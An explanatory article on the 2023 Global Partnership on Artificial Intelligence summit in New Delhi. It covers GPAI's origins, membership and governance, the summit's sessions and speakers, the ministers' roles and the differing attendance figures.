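# The 2023 Summit of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence in New Delhi

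## What was GPAI, and why did it meet in New Delhi in December 2023?

The 2023 GPAI Summit was the fourth annual meeting of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI), an alliance of 28 countries and the European Union that brings governments and experts together to run applied projects on AI. India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) organised the summit, which took place from 12 to 14 December 2023 at Bharat Mandapam, a convention centre in New Delhi. On the second day, the member governments approved a 14-paragraph text, GPAI's *2023 Ministerial Declaration* (2023), usually known as the New Delhi Declaration. India also took over the leadership of GPAI from Japan at the summit.

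### From study group to partnership

GPAI began as a Canadian and French idea inside the G7, the group of seven large industrial democracies. In June 2018, just before a G7 summit in Canada, the ministers Navdeep Bains and Frédérique Vidal signed the *Canada-France Statement on Artificial Intelligence* (2018), which the Government of Canada published. They wanted an "international study group" in which government experts would work with people from science, industry and civil society. The group would work independently, with a small permanent staff, and share its results within the G7.

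In December 2018 the two governments announced the mandate of an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence. A draft text from May 2019, the Government of Canada's *Declaration of the International Panel on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), still used that name and set out the commitments participants would make. At the Biarritz summit that August, the G7 leaders acknowledged a Global Partnership instead, according to the chronology in FCC Singapore's *Launch of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence by 15 Founding Members*. In October President Emmanuel Macron announced that two centres of expertise, in Paris and Montréal, would support the partnership, along with a secretariat at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), the Paris-based body of mostly rich democracies.

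The word "Panel" in GPAI's original name echoed the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, and GPAI kept some of that ambition after it was renamed. Its *Terms of Reference* (2022), the rules in force at the time of the New Delhi summit, gave it the task of assessing information about AI "on a comprehensive, objective, open, and transparent basis", a phrase that also appears in the climate panel's mandate. But the rules steered GPAI towards applied projects rather than writing "high-level AI norms or policy". They also excluded national defence from its work and placed no legally binding obligations on members. GPAI could make recommendations and build tools and datasets, but it could not regulate anyone.

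The United States was the last G7 country to join. Global Government Forum's *US abandons boycott of global AI partnership* (2020) attributes the reversal to a fear in Washington that staying out would give China too much influence. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence Can Serve Democracy* (2020), an op-ed of 27 May 2020, publicly made the case for joining by contrasting the partnership, a project of the G7 "together with other democratic countries", with the Chinese Communist Party's use of AI for surveillance and punishment. The G7 technology ministers agreed to the launch on 28 May, which Global Government Forum treats as GPAI's formal beginning. GPAI's founding is usually dated to 15 June 2020, when 15 founding members issued a joint statement: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, Mexico, New Zealand, South Korea, Singapore, Slovenia, the United Kingdom, the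 United States and the European Union.

### Twenty-nine members, without China

Brazil, the Netherlands, Poland and Spain joined after the first Council meeting, bringing GPAI to 19 members. Sources differ on how many countries joined in November 2021. Al-Monitor's *Israel joins international artificial intelligence group* (2021) reported that Israel and four other countries were admitted and four candidates were not, while the membership list in the OECD's *The Global Partnership on AI (GPAI)* shows six new members, for a total of 25. Argentina, Senegal, Serbia and Türkiye joined in November 2022, which raised the total to 29. It was still 29 when the New Delhi summit began.

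Indian releases refer to 29 "member-countries", though one of the 29 was the EU. Of the 28 countries listed in GPAI's *Community*, 14 were European, not counting Türkiye, and Senegal was the only African one. GPAI's principles and secretariat both came from the OECD, but six of the countries did not belong to it: Argentina, Brazil, India, Senegal, Serbia and Singapore.

China was conspicuously absent, as the Indian think tank Gateway House noted in its commentary on the summit. No rule barred it by name, and GPAI's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2021) described membership as open to all countries. Applicants did have to endorse the values of the OECD Recommendation on AI and be approved by the existing members, with a two-thirds vote required if any of them objected. On paper, the values would not have been much of an obstacle, since China had accepted nearly identical principles through the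 G20 in 2019. But two-thirds of the members seem unlikely to have voted to admit China to a body that the United States had joined in order to counter it.

The OECD Recommendation dates from May 2019, and GPAI copied its two main sections word for word into an annex of its own rules, so that a country outside the OECD could endorse the annex instead. The first section has five principles for those who build and run AI systems:

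- AI should serve inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being.
- It should respect the rule of law, human rights and democratic values, including privacy and fairness.
- People should know when they are dealing with an AI system, and those it harms should be able to challenge the outcome.
- Systems should be robust, secure and safe throughout their lifecycle.
- The people and organisations behind them should be accountable for how they work.

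The second section recommends that governments invest in research, open up data and infrastructure, allow for experiments in their regulation, prepare workers, and co-operate across borders. Despite these close ties, the two organisations were legally distinct until their AI work merged in July 2024, and every GPAI publication before then had to carry a disclaimer saying so.

### The machinery in 2023

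The New Delhi meeting followed rules that GPAI had revised at its Tokyo summit in November 2022. These rules divided GPAI's work among seven kinds of body.

| Body | Who sat in it | What it could decide |
|---|---|---|
| Ministerial Council | Ministers or deputy ministers of all members, normally once a year | Admission of members, themes of work, new Expert Support Centres, changes to the rules, public statements |
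| Executive Council | Officials of all members, three times a year | Budget, annual work plan, appointment of experts, creation and closure of working groups |
| Steering Committee | Six government representatives and six experts | Which experts joined which group; the draft of the work plan |
| Multistakeholder Experts Group (MEG) | All GPAI experts, as individuals | Its own chair and annual report; it could propose themes but not adopt them |
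| Working groups | Experts from the MEG | Which projects to propose, and the content of their own reports |
| Expert Support Centres | Staff of national institutes in Montréal and Paris | Nothing of substance: they organised meetings and handled project money |
| Secretariat | Staff at the OECD in Paris | Nothing of substance: it served the Council and the Steering Committee |

GPAI had four working groups, on responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation and commercialisation. The Montréal centre looked after the first two, and the Paris centre, run by the French research institute Inria, looked after the other two.

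GPAI projects started as proposals in working groups. The Steering Committee gathered the proposals into a work plan, which the Executive Council approved. The working group then carried out the project under at least three project leads, all of whom had to approve the result. Governments chose the themes and controlled the budget, but the experts were solely responsible for the finished report. A GPAI report was therefore not the agreed position of the 29 members, whereas a ministerial declaration came from the governments themselves. The Council needed a two-thirds majority for most decisions, but it voted only when a member objected, and a written proposal normally passed if no member objected within two weeks.

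Experts once had more say in GPAI. In 2021 the Steering Committee had six experts and only five government representatives, and it assessed membership applications and set up working groups. The Tokyo revision added a sixth government seat, for an emerging or developing country, and moved both tasks to the Executive Council, where only governments sat, though the committee could still comment and make proposals. In their declaration from the Tokyo summit (GPAI, 2022), ministers said the purpose was to "strengthen the dialogue between Members and Experts". The changes may have done that, but they also gave governments more control.

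Each member could nominate up to three experts, and other experts could nominate themselves. The total number of experts was capped at six times the number of members, or 174 with 29 members. Experts served unpaid three-year terms and, under the 2021 guidance, were asked to contribute six to eight hours a month.

GPAI's secretariat and projects were funded separately. Members were supposed to fund the secretariat in equal, voluntary shares. Alan Paic, the head of the secretariat, explained in October 2023 at a session of the UN's Internet Governance Forum that the two founders, France and Canada, had always supplied the basic project budget (the captions, rough in places, are in Internet Governance Forum's *IGF 2023* (2023)). A new pooled fund was to let the other members contribute. Canada had promised the Montréal centre up to 10 million Canadian dollars over five years. At the same session,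 Yoichi Iida, of Japan's communications ministry, described a proposal for a third Expert Support Centre in Tokyo. Iida thought the Executive Council had received it well, but the decision was up to the ministers.

### Whose turn it was

Three members led the Council at any time, in staggered one-year terms as Incoming Support Chair, Lead Chair and Outgoing Support Chair. The Lead Chair ran the meetings and was the members' main public spokesperson. Every year the Council elected a new Incoming Support Chair by simple majority, and that member became Lead Chair the following year. India won the November 2022 election. ETV Bharat reported that it received more than two-thirds of the first-preference votes, followed by Canada and the United States. India therefore became Incoming Support Chair for 2023, when Japan was Lead Chair and France was Outgoing Support Chair, and was due to become Lead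 Chair in 2024.

Why, then, was the 2023 summit not in Japan? The rules say that the Lead Chair hosts the annual summit unless the members agree otherwise. Iida's account at the Internet Governance Forum clears this up: a country hosts at the very start of its term as Lead Chair, so Japan had already had its summit. The record of the earlier meetings fits:

- **Montréal, 3–4 December 2020.** Canada began its term with a plenary held online, which Canadian Manufacturing's *Canada concludes plenary of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)* put at more than 200 experts.
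- **Paris, November 2021.** Canada handed over to France, in front of representatives of 18 member countries and the EU, according to Government of Canada's *Minister Champagne attends the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Paris Summit* (2021).
- **Tokyo, 21–22 November 2022.** Japan took over from France, and the ministers adopted their first declaration, as Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Results of GPAI Summit 2022* (2022) records.

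New Delhi was the next stop because India was the next Lead Chair.

India's title caused confusion because the handover came in mid-December, for a term named after the following year. Before the summit, the prime minister's site, narendramodi.in, correctly called India the "current incoming Support Chair" and the Lead Chair for 2024. In the opening speech on 12 December, Narendra Modi greeted the Japanese delegate, Hiroshi Yoshida, as the representative of the "Outgoing Chair". The closing release, reprinted in India Education Diary's *Three-Day GPAI Summit concluded today at Bharat Mandapam!* (2023), calls India "the Chair", and the Slovenian government wrote that India "currently" led GPAI. Access Partnership's *Access Alert* (2023) dates India's presidency from November 2022 in one passage and from November 2023 in another. India's G20 presidency, which ran until the end of November 2023,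 probably added to the confusion.

In their statement of 13 December, the ministers thanked Japan as the 2023 Lead Chair, named India as Incoming Support Chair, and looked ahead to India "as Lead Chair for 2024".

### A crowded autumn

GPAI met at the end of an unusually busy few months for AI diplomacy. At a summit chaired by India in New Delhi on 9 and 10 September, the G20 leaders adopted a declaration that included a passage on using AI responsibly. Both that declaration and GPAI's are known as the New Delhi Declaration, but China agreed only to the G20's.

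The G7 had started the Hiroshima AI Process in May 2023, under Japan's presidency, to deal with generative AI, which produces text and images. In October, the G7 leaders welcomed guiding principles and a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI (ITU Association of Japan, *GPAI Tokyo Expert Support Center*, 2025). Japan was also leading GPAI that year, and the G7 had asked GPAI and the OECD to support the process. Inma Martinez, who chaired the MEG, said the experts had matched their existing projects to the G7's list of concerns, which included detecting machine-made text. Iida hoped the proposed Tokyo centre would take on more work of this kind.

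On 1 and 2 November the United Kingdom held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, which focused on the risks of the most capable models. Twenty-eight countries and the EU signed the Bletchley Declaration. GPAI had the same number of members, but its membership was different and did not include China, which signed the declaration.

Late on 8 December, four days before the summit opened in New Delhi, negotiators for the European Parliament and the EU's member states reached a political agreement on the AI Act, a binding law enforced by fines. Twelve of GPAI's member countries belonged to the EU and would have to apply it. The G20, the G7 and the Bletchley group had also published their texts for the year before ministers arrived in India. GPAI's rules gave it no mandate to compete with any of them on norms. It could offer its projects and a membership that included India, Brazil and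 Senegal alongside the G7.

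## What took place over the three days?

GPAI's governing bodies and working groups held their regular meetings at Bharat Mandapam, while MeitY ran a public conference in the same building, with panels, prizes and an exhibition. GPAI's *Administrative Circular* (2023), a handbook for delegates, makes a similar distinction between the "core" governing meetings and the accompanying events.

### Forty-three meetings

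GPAI's *Agenda* (2023), the published programme, lists 43 meetings besides the ceremonies. Eight were GPAI's own sessions, one each for the four working groups, the Ministerial Council, the Executive Council, the Steering Committee and the MEG. GPAI's experts had nine side events, and the host had the other 26 meetings. Some meetings, marked with a dagger (†) in the programme, were by invitation only.

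| | 12 December | 13 December | 14 December |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPAI's own sessions | Responsible AI; Executive Council† | MEG plenary†; Ministerial Council†; Future of Work | Data Governance; Innovation and Commercialisation; Steering Committee† |
| Experts' side events | Global AI production networks; scaling responsible AI | AI for small businesses; generative AI at work; data spaces; Day of AI India; India and Africa | AI multilateralism after 2024; moderating harmful content |
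| Host's side events | Priority sectors; research symposium; health; language models; Bletchley follow-up†; equitable AI; fireside chat | Education; regulation; pitch fest; fireside chat; social risks; scaling up products; data; digital public infrastructure; applied research; neurotechnology; agriculture; UN advisory body | Climate; generative AI; awards; intellectual property; robustness and security; global AI divide; fireside chat |
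| Ceremonies | Inauguration, 17:00 | None | Closing, 17:00 |

The public could attend all of the host's 26 events except the Bletchley follow-up. The dinners on the first two evenings were also by invitation.

GPAI's *Event Schedule*, an online version with the names of announced speakers, marks the first day's fireside chat as cancelled, which leaves 42 meetings. MeitY's closing release instead gives a total of "around 30 sessions", both in India Education Diary's reprint and in FinTech BizNews' *India Shines As Global Hub For AI Innovation* (2023). MeitY did not explain the number. One guess is that it counted only the 25 remaining host events and the four working-group sessions, which make 29, and left out the experts' side events and the meetings of GPAI's permanent bodies.

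The release in India Education Diary describes 22 sessions. It omits the experts' nine side events and everything after lunch on 13 December except the ministers' adoption of their declaration. The agenda lists five of the host's panels and a working group for that afternoon. For the omitted sessions, the agenda shows what the organisers planned, but there is much less evidence of what happened. The agenda is also flawed, with the same description printed under the education session and the session on scaling up AI products.

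### Modi asks for a global framework

Narendra Modi opened the summit at 17:00 on 12 December, after the day's panels had finished. Much of his speech, published in full on the prime minister's official website, PMINDIA, was about India's own plans. Modi promised an "AI mission" to supply computing power to start-ups and researchers, and described a chatbot that helps farmers check their payments from government schemes.

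Modi spoke at length about the dangers of AI, citing deepfakes, cyberattacks, data theft and terrorists with AI-equipped weapons. He said AI could become the most important tool of development in the 21st century but could also play the greatest role in destroying it. Business Today's *GPAI Summit 2023* (2023) quoted only the second half of that statement.

Modi's main proposal was a global framework for the ethical use of AI, modelled on existing agreements on other international issues. It would include protocols for testing and deploying "high-risk or frontier AI tools" (frontier tools are the most capable ones). He wanted countries to complete the framework "within a given time limit" and not to waste a moment, but he named neither a date nor a drafting body. GPAI's rules steered it away from writing norms, so it was not an obvious candidate to draft the framework. MeitY still listed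 Modi's call second among the summit's ten major outcomes, although nobody had yet answered it.

Modi also asked whether a software watermark could show that AI had generated a piece of information or a product, so that people would know about its limitations. The Hindu connected this with suggestions for labelling AI-generated images, which fraudsters had used for fake clips of celebrities. Modi then asked whether an audit could sort AI tools into red, yellow and green according to their capabilities. He put this question to experts in India's central and state governments, not to the foreign delegations, so it was not a proposal for GPAI. He did not explain in the speech who would carry out the audit or what a red rating would mean.

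Modi's other questions for the experts included how much testing a tool should undergo before its release and which datasets could be used to train and test it. The safety sessions were a natural place to look for answers to at least the first question.

### Safety and governance

The follow-up to the Bletchley summit had already taken place behind closed doors that morning. Its stated purpose was to review the results of the British meeting, which included a statement on safety testing. In that statement, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), ten countries, the EU and ten companies recognised the importance of bringing governments and AI developers together. All ten countries and the EU were founding members of GPAI, but India, the host in New Delhi, was not part of the statement. The session may therefore have been useful to India and to the other GPAI members that had no part in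 it.

GPAI's schedule lists no speakers for the Bletchley follow-up session, and MeitY did not report what participants discussed. One delegate, Ambassador Tadej Rupel, probably attended. According to the Slovenian government's *Slovenia at Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Summit in India*, he went to side events on AI safety and on health on 12 December. The Bletchley follow-up was the only event that day with safety in its title, and it came straight after the health panel in the same room.

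There is just as little record of the session on the UN's High-Level Advisory Body on AI. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, had set up this group of 39 experts that autumn to work on the global governance of AI, as BOOM's *United Nations Announces 39-Member Advisory Body For Global AI Governance* reported. The United Nations' *Members of the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence* names Carme Artigas, a former Spanish state secretary, and James Manyika of Google as its co-chairs. Members of the body were to discuss how the many existing initiatives on AI might converge. The organisers scheduled the session from 18:00 to 19:30 on 13 December. The Ministerial Council was due to end at 18:00, and an official dinner began at 19:00.

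Again, the schedule lists no speakers and the closing release does not describe the discussion. Two members of the UN body, Amandeep Singh Gill and Sharad Sharma, were announced as speakers on other panels, so at least some of its members were probably in New Delhi. MeitY counted it as a major outcome that India had brought the UN body and the UK summit together at one event. Both were on the programme, but the ministry mentioned no result, so it is unclear whether their representatives settled anything with GPAI.

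Gill, then the UN Secretary-General's envoy on technology, gave the keynote for the panel on international regulation on the morning of 13 December. The announced panel included Thomas Schneider, chair of the Council of Europe's committee on AI; Baratang Miya, founder of Girl Hype Women Who Code; David Weller of Google; Mary Snapp of Microsoft; and Abhishek Singh, a senior MeitY official. MeitY also mentioned participants from the OECD and the British trade association techUK.

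According to GPAI's agenda, the panel was to weigh sectoral regulation, which sets separate rules for AI in fields such as health or finance, against horizontal regulation, which applies one set of rules to all of them. MeitY's release, carried in India Education Diary, does not record which approach the panel preferred. MeitY wrote that an "urgency to regulate AI within the next six months" had "echoed through the session", but did not say who had made the call. It is unclear whether the speakers meant national laws or an international agreement. Six months would have been fast for either, since even the EU's AI Act was not yet law.

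The next session, at 11:30 that day, covered social risks. Gabriela Ramos, the head of social and human sciences at UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, gave the keynote. She appeared with Joanna Bryson of the Hertie School in Berlin, David Leslie of the Alan Turing Institute in London, and Ajay Kumar Sood, the Indian government's principal scientific adviser. The schedule also listed Pandu Nayak of Google Search, Madhulika Srikumar of the Partnership on AI, and Manu Chopra, the head of the Indian start-up Karya.

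The organisers had asked this panel to develop initial guidance on the safe use of generative AI, address the particular problems of developing countries, and prioritise technical standards. MeitY reported that the panel discussed how responsible AI could prevent harm, especially to marginalised groups. It praised the speakers' "actionable strategies" but did not name any, and its account does not mention any guidance written by the panel.

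The session on robustness and security, on the last afternoon, is the best documented because IndiaAI, the Indian government's AI portal, published a separate write-up of it, *Navigating challenges and opportunities in the era of advanced technology*. Sanjay Bahl, the head of India's computer emergency response team, moderated. Debjani Ghosh, president of the Indian technology association Nasscom, and Rohit Chauhan of Mastercard gave the keynotes, and Schneider spoke again.

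Part of the discussion was about weaknesses in AI systems. Many algorithms already in use become unreliable when conditions are uncertain, and generative models also make things up, leak information and produce toxic text. The remarks that IndiaAI quotes at length were about the economy and cybercrime. Bahl argued that AI would have a bigger impact than computers or the internet because it was bringing the cost of production down to zero. Ghosh wanted AI deployed on a large scale to bring growth back to its pre-pandemic level, and saw cybercrime as one of the biggest risks of doing so. She said password attacks had risen from 3 billion in 2022 to 30 billion in 2023, and cybercrime was on course to cost the world $8 trillion.

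These figures, for which the portal gives no source, cover cybercrime in general, so they are little help in judging how often AI systems fail or how easily attackers can manipulate them. MeitY's summary also focuses mainly on AI as a tool for defenders, which could spot threats faster, predict attackers' behaviour and launch countermeasures automatically. The speakers raised the possibility of using AI to secure other AI systems. Neither account reports a proposal for testing AI before release, which Modi had asked about two days earlier.

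A panel on generative AI that morning brought together technology companies, academics and the International Labour Organization. Participants thought the G7's Hiroshima principles could help draft risk-based rules.

The schedule lists Anna Makanju, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, on the first day's panel on equitable AI. She called for an international body to keep powerful technologies safe and spread their benefits fairly, according to Open Source For You's *OpenAI’s Developer Gathering Uniting Indian Talent To Address AI Safety Concerns*. Her proposal for an institution went further than Modi's framework, which did not include one. Makanju also announced a January meeting in Bengaluru where Indian developers and OpenAI's product leaders would work on difficult safety problems, Business Today reported.

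### From crop data to copyright

Most of the remaining panels were about putting AI to use, often in India.

**Health.** Ricardo Baptista Leite, the head of HealthAI, and V.K. Paul, a member of the Indian government think tank NITI Aayog, gave the keynotes. The programme covered diagnosis, drug discovery, help for medical staff and the ethics of using AI in care.

The agriculture panel took place on the afternoon of 13 December and went unreported. The day before, Vijay Shekhar Sharma, the founder of the payments company Paytm, had called farmers the "least data-integrated" people in India. According to The Hindu, he hoped AI could take account of differences in land and ecology and match crops to demand.

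**Language models.** Speakers discussed speech recognition for Indian languages and stressed that language models need training data from many cultures and multilingual data for evaluation. MeitY promoted Bhashini, the government's language technology platform.

A panel with Amit Agrawal, who heads the agency that issues India's national identity numbers, argued for more open data sharing, services that work with one another and an end to unfair contracts. On the first day, Kavita Bhatia of MeitY suggested that equitable access to computing power would not be enough without an answer to who owns the data and how it crosses borders. According to The Hindu, she said GPAI's data governance working group would take this up. MeitY's summary of the session the group held two days later is about "data justice", meaning attention to social and economic fairness in the use of data for AI, and does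 not mention data flows.

Justice Pratibha Singh of the Delhi High Court opened a discussion of patents and copyright for things AI creates. One case discussed was that of DABUS, an AI system whose owner has sought to have it recognized as an inventor.

Vilas Dhar, president of the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, gave the keynote at the climate session. The panel favoured AI farming tools suited to local conditions and thought GPAI could bring together experts on AI and climate.

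The Slovenian government wrote that on 12 December it had welcomed three of these subjects, climate change, global health and sustainable agriculture, as proposed themes for 2025. It presumably did so at the closed meeting of GPAI's Executive Council that evening, the only governing-body meeting on the day's agenda.

### Papers, pitches and prizes

The research symposium took up the whole first morning. MeitY organised it with the Centre for Responsible AI (CeRAI) at IIT Madras, on the theme of responsible AI in the public sector. CeRAI's call for abstracts, *GPAI Summit 2023* (2023), described it as a platform for researchers to work with other AI experts. Submissions came from more than 36 countries, according to India Education Diary's *Research Symposium at the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Reviewers chose 11 submissions, and invited speakers contributed four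 more papers, for a total of 15.

Several papers were more concrete than the panels. One examined the use of AI in health care in Rwanda, and another tested several algorithms that screen for diabetic eye disease in public clinics. Jens Meijen and Niharika Gujela made recommendations for public registers of the algorithms that governments use. Ramayya Krishnan and three co-authors wrote about the danger of "correlated failures" in generative AI, in which many systems fail together because they depend on the same technology. The organisers planned to release a book of extended abstracts at the end.

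Companies showed their products at the Global AI Expo throughout the summit. MeitY counted more than 100 start-ups. *Advancing Ethical AI Innovations and Global Collaboration for a Secure Technological Future* (2024), an article in the Indian government magazine *Informatics*, lists 150 "startups and major tech companies". The figures could both be right, since only the second includes large firms.

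The pitch fest on 13 December was the event most directly relevant to GPAI's finances, because it let GPAI's experts present their projects to possible funders other than France and Canada. The schedule listed people from the Gates Foundation, the American, German and Japanese development agencies, and Tata Trusts, among others. A jury heard ten pitches, on subjects such as repositories of public algorithms and the effect of AI on workers in Latin America.

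MeitY's release is inconsistent about what the event was for. The list of outcomes describes it as a chance for "upcoming startups" to pitch their products, but the projects in the day-by-day account are the kind GPAI's experts ran, which fits the agenda. The ministry did not report any donor promising money.

Start-ups competed for the AI Gamechangers Award on the last morning. Legality Simplified's *Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Summit 2023* (2023) lists the award's themes as health, climate change, a resilient society, sustainable agriculture and "Collaborative AI for Global Partnership", an Indian idea for countries to pool resources for AI research. A committee had picked ten finalists, who pitched to a jury that included Inma Martinez of the MEG, investors and two MeitY officials. The jury chose six for awards.

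Civil servants ran the closing ceremony, which began at 17:00 on 14 December. Bhatia introduced it, Abhishek Singh summarised the three days, and S. Krishnan, the top official at MeitY, thanked the participants and spoke about the summit's value for AI in India. The winners of the Gamechangers awards and of YUVAi, a youth competition that Intel organised with a MeitY agency, received their honours on stage.

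### Twenty-two thousand or three thousand?

MeitY reported more than 22,000 participants, including over 15,000 online. Informatics repeats both numbers and adds that more than 150 AI experts came from around the world. The Slovenian government, however, reported 3,000 participants.

Most of the gap comes from the online audience. Without it, MeitY's count falls to about 7,000 people at Bharat Mandapam, still more than twice the Slovenian figure. Neither government explained its method, but MeitY may have included visitors who came only for the expo or counted people again each day, while Slovenia may have counted only delegates and invited guests. The 22,000 is best read as the summit's total audience, including livestream viewers, and 3,000 to 7,000 is a more reasonable estimate of in-person attendance.

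## Who came, and what did the two Indian ministers do as hosts?

All 29 members of GPAI sent delegates to New Delhi, according to MeitY's closing release in India Education Diary. A notice from before the summit, *India to host annual GPAI Summit 2023* (2023), had announced "senior-level government delegations" from all of them. The available accounts of the summit name the representatives of only five members, including India.

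### Four named visitors

| Member | Representative | Post | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Hiroshi Yoshida | Vice-Minister for Policy Coordination, Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications | Senior civil servant |
| United Kingdom | Viscount Camrose | Minister for AI and Intellectual Property | Junior minister |
| France | Jean-Noël Barrot | Minister Delegate for Digital Affairs | Minister serving under a full minister |
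| Slovenia | Tadej Rupel | National Coordinator for External Aspects of Digitalisation, AI and Cyber Security | Ambassador |

Yoshida, Camrose and Barrot joined Rajeev Chandrasekhar at a press briefing on 13 December. Rediff Money's *Global AI Partnership Adopts New Delhi Declaration* (2023), a PTI news agency report, lists their government posts. Barrot's title here comes from France Alumni India's statement *Visit of Jean-Noël Barrot to India* (2023). The Slovenian government wrote that Rupel represented it at the summit and the Ministerial Council.

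None of the four was a full cabinet minister, and Yoshida, whose post is for career officials, was not a politician. But Modi greeted him from the stage as "Minister of Japan", according to the speech text on PMINDIA. GPAI's rules allowed deputy ministers to sit on the Ministerial Council, and Rupel's presence suggests that a member could also send a diplomat.

A parliamentary vice-minister had also chaired the Council for Japan in Tokyo a year earlier, according to *GPAIサミット2022結果概要*, the Cabinet Office of Japan's summary of that summit. The French and Indian ministers, Barrot and Chandrasekhar, gave opening speeches there online, so both had been dealing with GPAI for at least a year when they met in New Delhi.

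Neither MeitY's release nor the news agencies' reports identify the other 24 delegations. The declaration opens with "We, Ministers" but lists no names. The OECD's page of *GPAI Declarations* has a summary record of the Council's December 2024 meeting in Belgrade, but none for December 2023. Slovenia published a group photograph of the heads of delegation without identifying them. MeitY mentioned delegates from the United States and Singapore on the data panel but did not name them.

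None of this shows who led the delegations of the United States, Canada, Germany, South Korea, Serbia, Senegal or the European Commission. Other governments may have named their delegates in their own announcements, so five is a minimum.

Some members' contingents included experts and consultants as well as diplomats. Slovenia listed four of its nationals among the participating experts, including Maja Bogataj Jančič, who co-chaired the data governance working group. It also joined UNESCO in promoting the Global Forum on the Ethics of AI, which Slovenia was to host in February 2024. Japan's economy ministry had hired PwC Consulting to follow GPAI's work, and the firm's consultants attended the summit and 33 of its side events, according to their final report to the ministry, *イノベーションの促進に資するAIガバナンスに関する国際的な動向の調査* (2024).

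MeitY listed seven international organisations at the inauguration: the OECD, UNESCO, the standards body ISO, the World Economic Forum, the World Bank, the UN Development Programme and the Commonwealth. It ended the list with "etc", so there were probably more. The Slovenian government described the OECD and UNESCO as members of GPAI, but neither was among the 29 members.

UNESCO was especially visible. It sent Gabriela Ramos, who spoke on social risks, and Mariagrazia Squicciarini, who gave a keynote at the session on education. The panel at that session wanted schools and universities to work more closely with industry, and asked for students to be included on future AI panels.

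### Yoshida on procedure, Camrose on safety

Yoshida spoke at the inauguration on behalf of the outgoing chair. He congratulated India and said that generative AI had spread throughout society that year. He mainly argued that because the technology affects everyone, governing it "necessitates deliberation through a multi-stakeholder approach", meaning that companies, researchers and civil society should take part alongside governments.

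GPAI already worked this way, so Yoshida took little risk. But wide consultation is slow, and at the same ceremony Modi asked countries to complete a global framework within a time limit. Neither Yoshida nor Modi explained how countries could consult widely and still meet a deadline.

Camrose told the news agency ANI the next day that AI could bring great prosperity, particularly in India, where he saw "so many fascinating use cases" across communities and regions. "But to get there, it has to be safe," he said. He said Britain was working on safety with India, Europe and "all the countries of the world" (Lokmat Times, *AI has many use cases but safety is key*, 2023).

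It was what one would expect from the government that had hosted the Bletchley summit six weeks earlier, and he offered no new proposal on safety. He called GPAI "a really important part" of making AI safe, but thought its machinery might need "a little bit of adjustment", though he did not say which part. ANI published its story at 14:45, 15 minutes before the Ministerial Council was due to begin, so he may have had the council's agenda in mind.

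### Vaishnaw promises "some consensus"

Ashwini Vaishnaw was the more senior of the two Indian ministers. He sat in the Cabinet as minister for electronics and information technology, railways, and communications. Modi acknowledged the difference in rank in his greeting at the inauguration, calling Vaishnaw, but not Chandrasekhar, "my Cabinet colleague".

Vaishnaw made his most informative remarks before the summit. "The world's thinking on AI is converging," he said at a preview event, according to CIOTechOutlook's *India In Talks on Ethical AI use and Guardrails* (2023). He said people now understood both the benefits and the dangers of AI and accepted the need for guardrails. India was still negotiating a declaration with the other members on how to use AI and where to set its limits. On 11 December he told reporters that "we will be able to arrive at some consensus", IANS's *GPAI Summit*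 reported.

Thinking was converging on general principles, as the Bletchley Declaration had shown. There was much less agreement about law, since the EU had chosen binding rules and the G7 a voluntary code. Ivana Bartoletti, the global privacy officer of the Indian technology company Wipro, was more cautious in the same IANS report, saying there was alignment "to an extent" on using AI responsibly. The members already shared a set of principles, so "some consensus" was a modest target.

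Vaishnaw also wanted countries to build "a collaborative structure" that would make AI tools available to many more people. He said India would talk to the other members about working together on sustainable agriculture and digital public infrastructure (DPI). DPI means shared digital systems, such as India's national identity scheme, that governments and companies can build services on.

Vaishnaw's speech at the inauguration returned to these practical uses. According to MeitY's summary, he talked about public services in people's native languages, lessons tailored to each student, AI-assisted diagnosis and farming methods that use resources better. PTI's report, in Rediff Money's *AI's Potential & Challenges* (2023), has more on the difficulties. Vaishnaw said that AI does not respect geographical boundaries and that disruptive technologies raise the question of how society should respond.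 Neither account includes an answer from him, beyond India's commitment to "inclusive growth" and to spreading access to technology.

MeitY's account of the summit does not mention Vaishnaw again after the inauguration, and the agencies' reports do not say that he attended any later session. He may well have attended closed meetings or dinners, but there is no evidence that he took a prominent part on the second or third day.

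### Chandrasekhar names a deadline

Chandrasekhar, the Minister of State at MeitY, also held the skills and water portfolios. He had represented India at the Bletchley summit, and on 3 November, the day after it ended, he told reporters in New Delhi that GPAI would continue the discussion of AI's risks in December and that governments would then work urgently towards the next AI safety summit, in South Korea in 2024. By then, he said, "we will have the global framework in place" (The Hans India's *After UK, India summit to pave the way for global framework*).

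Modi's speech did not include this date, which was very optimistic. The South Korean summit was about six months away, and the Bletchley signatories had pledged to work on assessing risks, which is far short of agreeing on a framework. Chandrasekhar did not name anyone to draft one. IANS nevertheless repeated the timetable on 11 December and again the next day, in Lokmat Times' *Global AI conclave* (2023), so the press was still reporting it as the summit opened.

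His views on regulation in November are unclear. He argued that "innovation must not get ahead of regulation", which sounds like a case for early rules, but he also warned against demonising technology "to a point that we regulate it out of existence". The two statements are compatible if he wanted early but light rules, though he did not say what those rules should contain.

At the inauguration, Chandrasekhar said India was "all in for emerging technologies". He presented AI in health care, agriculture and translation as a natural extension of the country's digital public infrastructure, and Vaishnaw gave much the same message. Chandrasekhar said more than Vaishnaw about GPAI, which he described as a group of nations able to shape the future of AI together, with "clear and accountable guardrails" to ensure safety and trust.

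### One documented chat out of three

GPAI's agenda listed a fireside chat for each day of the summit, in which an unnamed "Hon. Minister" would talk with industry leaders and visiting ministers. Only the 13 December chat is documented as following that plan. The organisers apparently cancelled the first. The third took place, but MeitY's account does not mention a minister.

The founders of seven Indian companies, including Karya, Qure.ai and Haptik, discussed the government's strategy for supporting AI start-ups. Pankaj Doval of the *Times of India* moderated. The founders spoke approvingly of research centres, training, common data standards and new legal frameworks, and wanted attention paid to patent law. MeitY did not record anyone from the government being there to respond.

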